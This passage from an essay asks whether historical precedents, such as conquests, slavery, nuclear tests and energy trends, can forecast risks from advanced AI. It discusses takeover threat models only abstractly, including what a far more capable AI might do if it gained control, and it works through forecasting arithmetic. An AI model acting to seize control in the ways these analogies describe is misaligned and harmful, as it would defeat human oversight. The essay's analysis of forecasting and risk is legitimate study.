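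These cases are good evidence that such things can happen, but we can't use them to estimate how often, because Miller chose cases in which they did. For example, he includes the European conquest of Africa but not Ethiopia's defeat of an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. In a comment on *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, he agreed that it would have been stronger with some successful defences. Most of the cases are also analogies by Yudkowsky's test. In Peru, for example, both sides were people who needed food and sleep.

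### Does the claim of no precedent shield itself from evidence?

*But AI is Different*, a 2026 essay by an unnamed writer in a Substack newsletter, directly attacks the claim that machine intelligence has no precedent. The writer notices that people who fear superintelligence answer historical objections the same way each time. When a critic says rulers controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, they reply that slaves had limited power and human goals. When a critic says AI companies still depend on computing capacity that is slow to build, they reply that a smarter system would find a way around that.

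According to the essay, these replies protect the belief from any possible evidence: that superintelligence lies outside every reference class, that enough intelligence overcomes every obstacle, and that nobody has described the system in enough detail to say what it couldn't do. Evidence from present AI can't count against the belief either, because the belief is about future AI. In the essay's view, this explains why well-informed people can look at the same facts and put the risk at anything from 1% to 50%.

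The essay also argues that we are bad at explaining even the past. Historians still disagree about what ended slavery, and economists about how much the internet added to GDP. If people can't agree on causes with full archives, they should expect to do worse when reasoning about a machine that doesn't exist. The essay quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the factions of the Russian Revolution, who argued at length about the working class and the laws of history but missed what he thinks matters most for economic development, such as enterprise and voluntary exchange.

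A reader's comment under the essay argues that history can't settle what a new mechanism will do. The reader accepts that earlier technologies are a good guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy, but thinks it would be a mistake to conclude that because electricity, television and the internet didn't automate all cognitive work, AI won't either. There is a fairly clear way for AI to do an accountant's job, which was never true of television.

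Another commenter, who claims to be an autonomous AI agent, says that putting AI in a class with slaves or past technology panics takes as much judgement as leaving it out. The commenter argues that if we know too little to say that AI is different, as the essay holds, we can't say that it is relevantly the same either.

The essay is right that somebody who answers every objection with "it will be smarter than that" has stopped making a prediction. But people can also claim that AI is different, name the difference and say how to check it. One such claim is that AI will soon do AI research without people. In a test by Epoch AI in October, two models failed to match a recent human training method, which counts against the claim for now, though a success in a similar test would count in its favour.

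The essay's appeal to track records is also weaker than it looks. The writer says that arguments of this form have predicted badly, but doesn't count how many succeeded or failed. "Philosophical arguments about unprecedented things" is a very loose reference class and would have to include the arguments that turned out to be right.

### Can anyone predict something that has never been seen?

Morris's turkey was well fed every morning until it was killed for Thanksgiving. After 300 safe mornings, Laplace's rule would have put the chance that the next one would be different at only 1 in 302. The arithmetic is correct, and the turkey may not be able to make a better estimate without knowing why the farmer feeds it.

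Morris told 80,000 Hours that we would need to understand things nobody has ever seen, which he considers impossible by definition. He compares our position to that of an Ice Age forager who is told that the world economy will grow thirtyfold. The forager might understand the number, but not that it would mean farming, kings and new diseases.

The forager is a good warning about predicting details, but it is too strong to call prediction impossible. Physicists worked out that a nuclear chain reaction could release enormous energy years before anybody had produced one. Yudkowsky points out that people foresaw nuclear weapons and aeroplanes, but not their dates. In each case, some people were still saying two years beforehand that it would take another fifty. We can therefore learn from a mechanism that something is possible, and sometimes that it is likely in the end, without learning when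 it will happen. Physical limits are a more reliable guide still. Nobody has seen a civilisation that uses 10^16 watts, but we know roughly how much its waste heat would warm the Earth.

Some old trends remain useful after a new event, because the event breaks only those whose causes it changes. AI that did most engineering could change how fast chips improve, but it wouldn't change how much sunlight reaches the Earth, and it might take years to affect how long a city council needs to approve a power line.

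### Does novelty make something more dangerous?

The first atomic test had no precedent either. Before the test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might set off a fusion reaction in the air and burn the atmosphere. They had no base rate, so they calculated how fast such a reaction would lose heat, and concluded correctly that it couldn't sustain itself. Nine years later, the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

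Both events were new, but only one was more dangerous than the experts thought. So the lack of a precedent doesn't by itself show that something is dangerous. But it does mean that people can't learn from past accidents, which is one of the main ways they make things safe. Aeroplanes, for example, became safer largely because investigators studied thousands of accidents. The lack of a precedent matters most if the first accident could be too large to recover from.

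*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that if there is even a 1% chance that we develop a technology within a decade that humanity might not survive, the risk deserves urgent research and investment in precautions. The commenter who claims to be an AI agent argues similarly that wide uncertainty is a reason for caution when the worst outcome is so much larger than the others.

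This argument seems right for research, which costs little compared with the possible loss. It doesn't establish how much progress to give up, since delay could also lead to deaths if AI would have helped to cure diseases. Even a 1% chance also needs to be justified, because Davidson's and Freitas-Groff's tables show that a different starting assumption can easily change a small probability by a factor of ten or more.

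### Predicting the parts separately

The reader who defended causal argument against *But AI is Different* also suggested a sensible compromise, using history for some questions about AI but not others. We can divide a forecast into parts, look for precedents for each, and reason from causes only where there are none. Miller does something similar for risks, but the method works better for quantities such as energy, because we have complete records of them and not just chosen examples.

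For example, how much electricity could AI use in 2030? Demand depends on what AI will be able to do, and history is little help with that. Supply depends on how fast people build power stations and grids, which they have been doing for well over a century. Using the figures given earlier for present use and the IEA's growth forecast:

- the world uses about 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, and the total should grow by 3.6% a year
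- four years of growth would add about 4,600 terawatt-hours
- AI uses about 267 now
- so if AI took all the growth, it would use about 4,800 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 14% of the world's electricity

That is five times what the IEA expects all data centres to use. We get a rough ceiling without knowing how capable AI will be. AI companies could exceed it if they outbid other users or build their own power stations faster than forecasters expect, but they probably couldn't exceed it tenfold in four years.

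The ceiling is less useful for 2045, when machines might build power stations with little human help. A precedent can therefore be useful for a few years and then stop applying, so a forecaster should say what would make it stop.

Adoption has precedents too, such as the slow electrification of factories, but people disagree about which adopters to compare. The AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Both could be right about different industries, since a hospital that waits ten years to adopt AI will probably still have patients, while an advertising agency that waits that long may lose its customers to a faster rival.

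Some questions about machine intelligence have no useful precedent, including whether AI can do all of AI research and what a system far more capable than people would do if it gained control. For these we have to rely on causal arguments and on experiments with present systems. Long causal arguments need particular care. If an argument has five steps, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, all five have only a 33% chance of being right, though the conclusion could still be true for other reasons.

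Dividing a forecast into parts also makes it easy to forget that the parts affect each other. Faster AI research might produce better robots, which could speed up construction, which would supply more computing for research. The combination could be new even if each part looks ordinary alone.

### Does each side apply its own standard?

Some people reject Morris's energy curve because machine intelligence has no precedent, but use the growth of computing power to predict when it will arrive. These positions can be consistent, because computation affects the quality of AI models more directly, while the energy record mostly covers heating, transport and industry. But people produced the growth in computing, as they did the growth in energy use, so anyone who says that AI will break old trends needs to explain why the computing trend will last, at least until the date they predict.

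Similarly, some people who fear AI accept Pizarro as a precedent but reject the long history of masters controlling slaves. They can defend this with a general principle, for instance that the more capable side usually wins. Slavery fits that principle, because masters usually had better weapons and organisation. But they must then also count cases where the more capable side lost, such as Adwa.

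Sceptics have the same obligation. Many of them point out that people have wrongly predicted human-level AI since the 1960s, which is a fair use of a base rate, but they should also count the predictions of what AI would never do, which have a poor record too. Stiefel and Coggan's energy calculation, for example, fits badly with what GPT-3 could already do.
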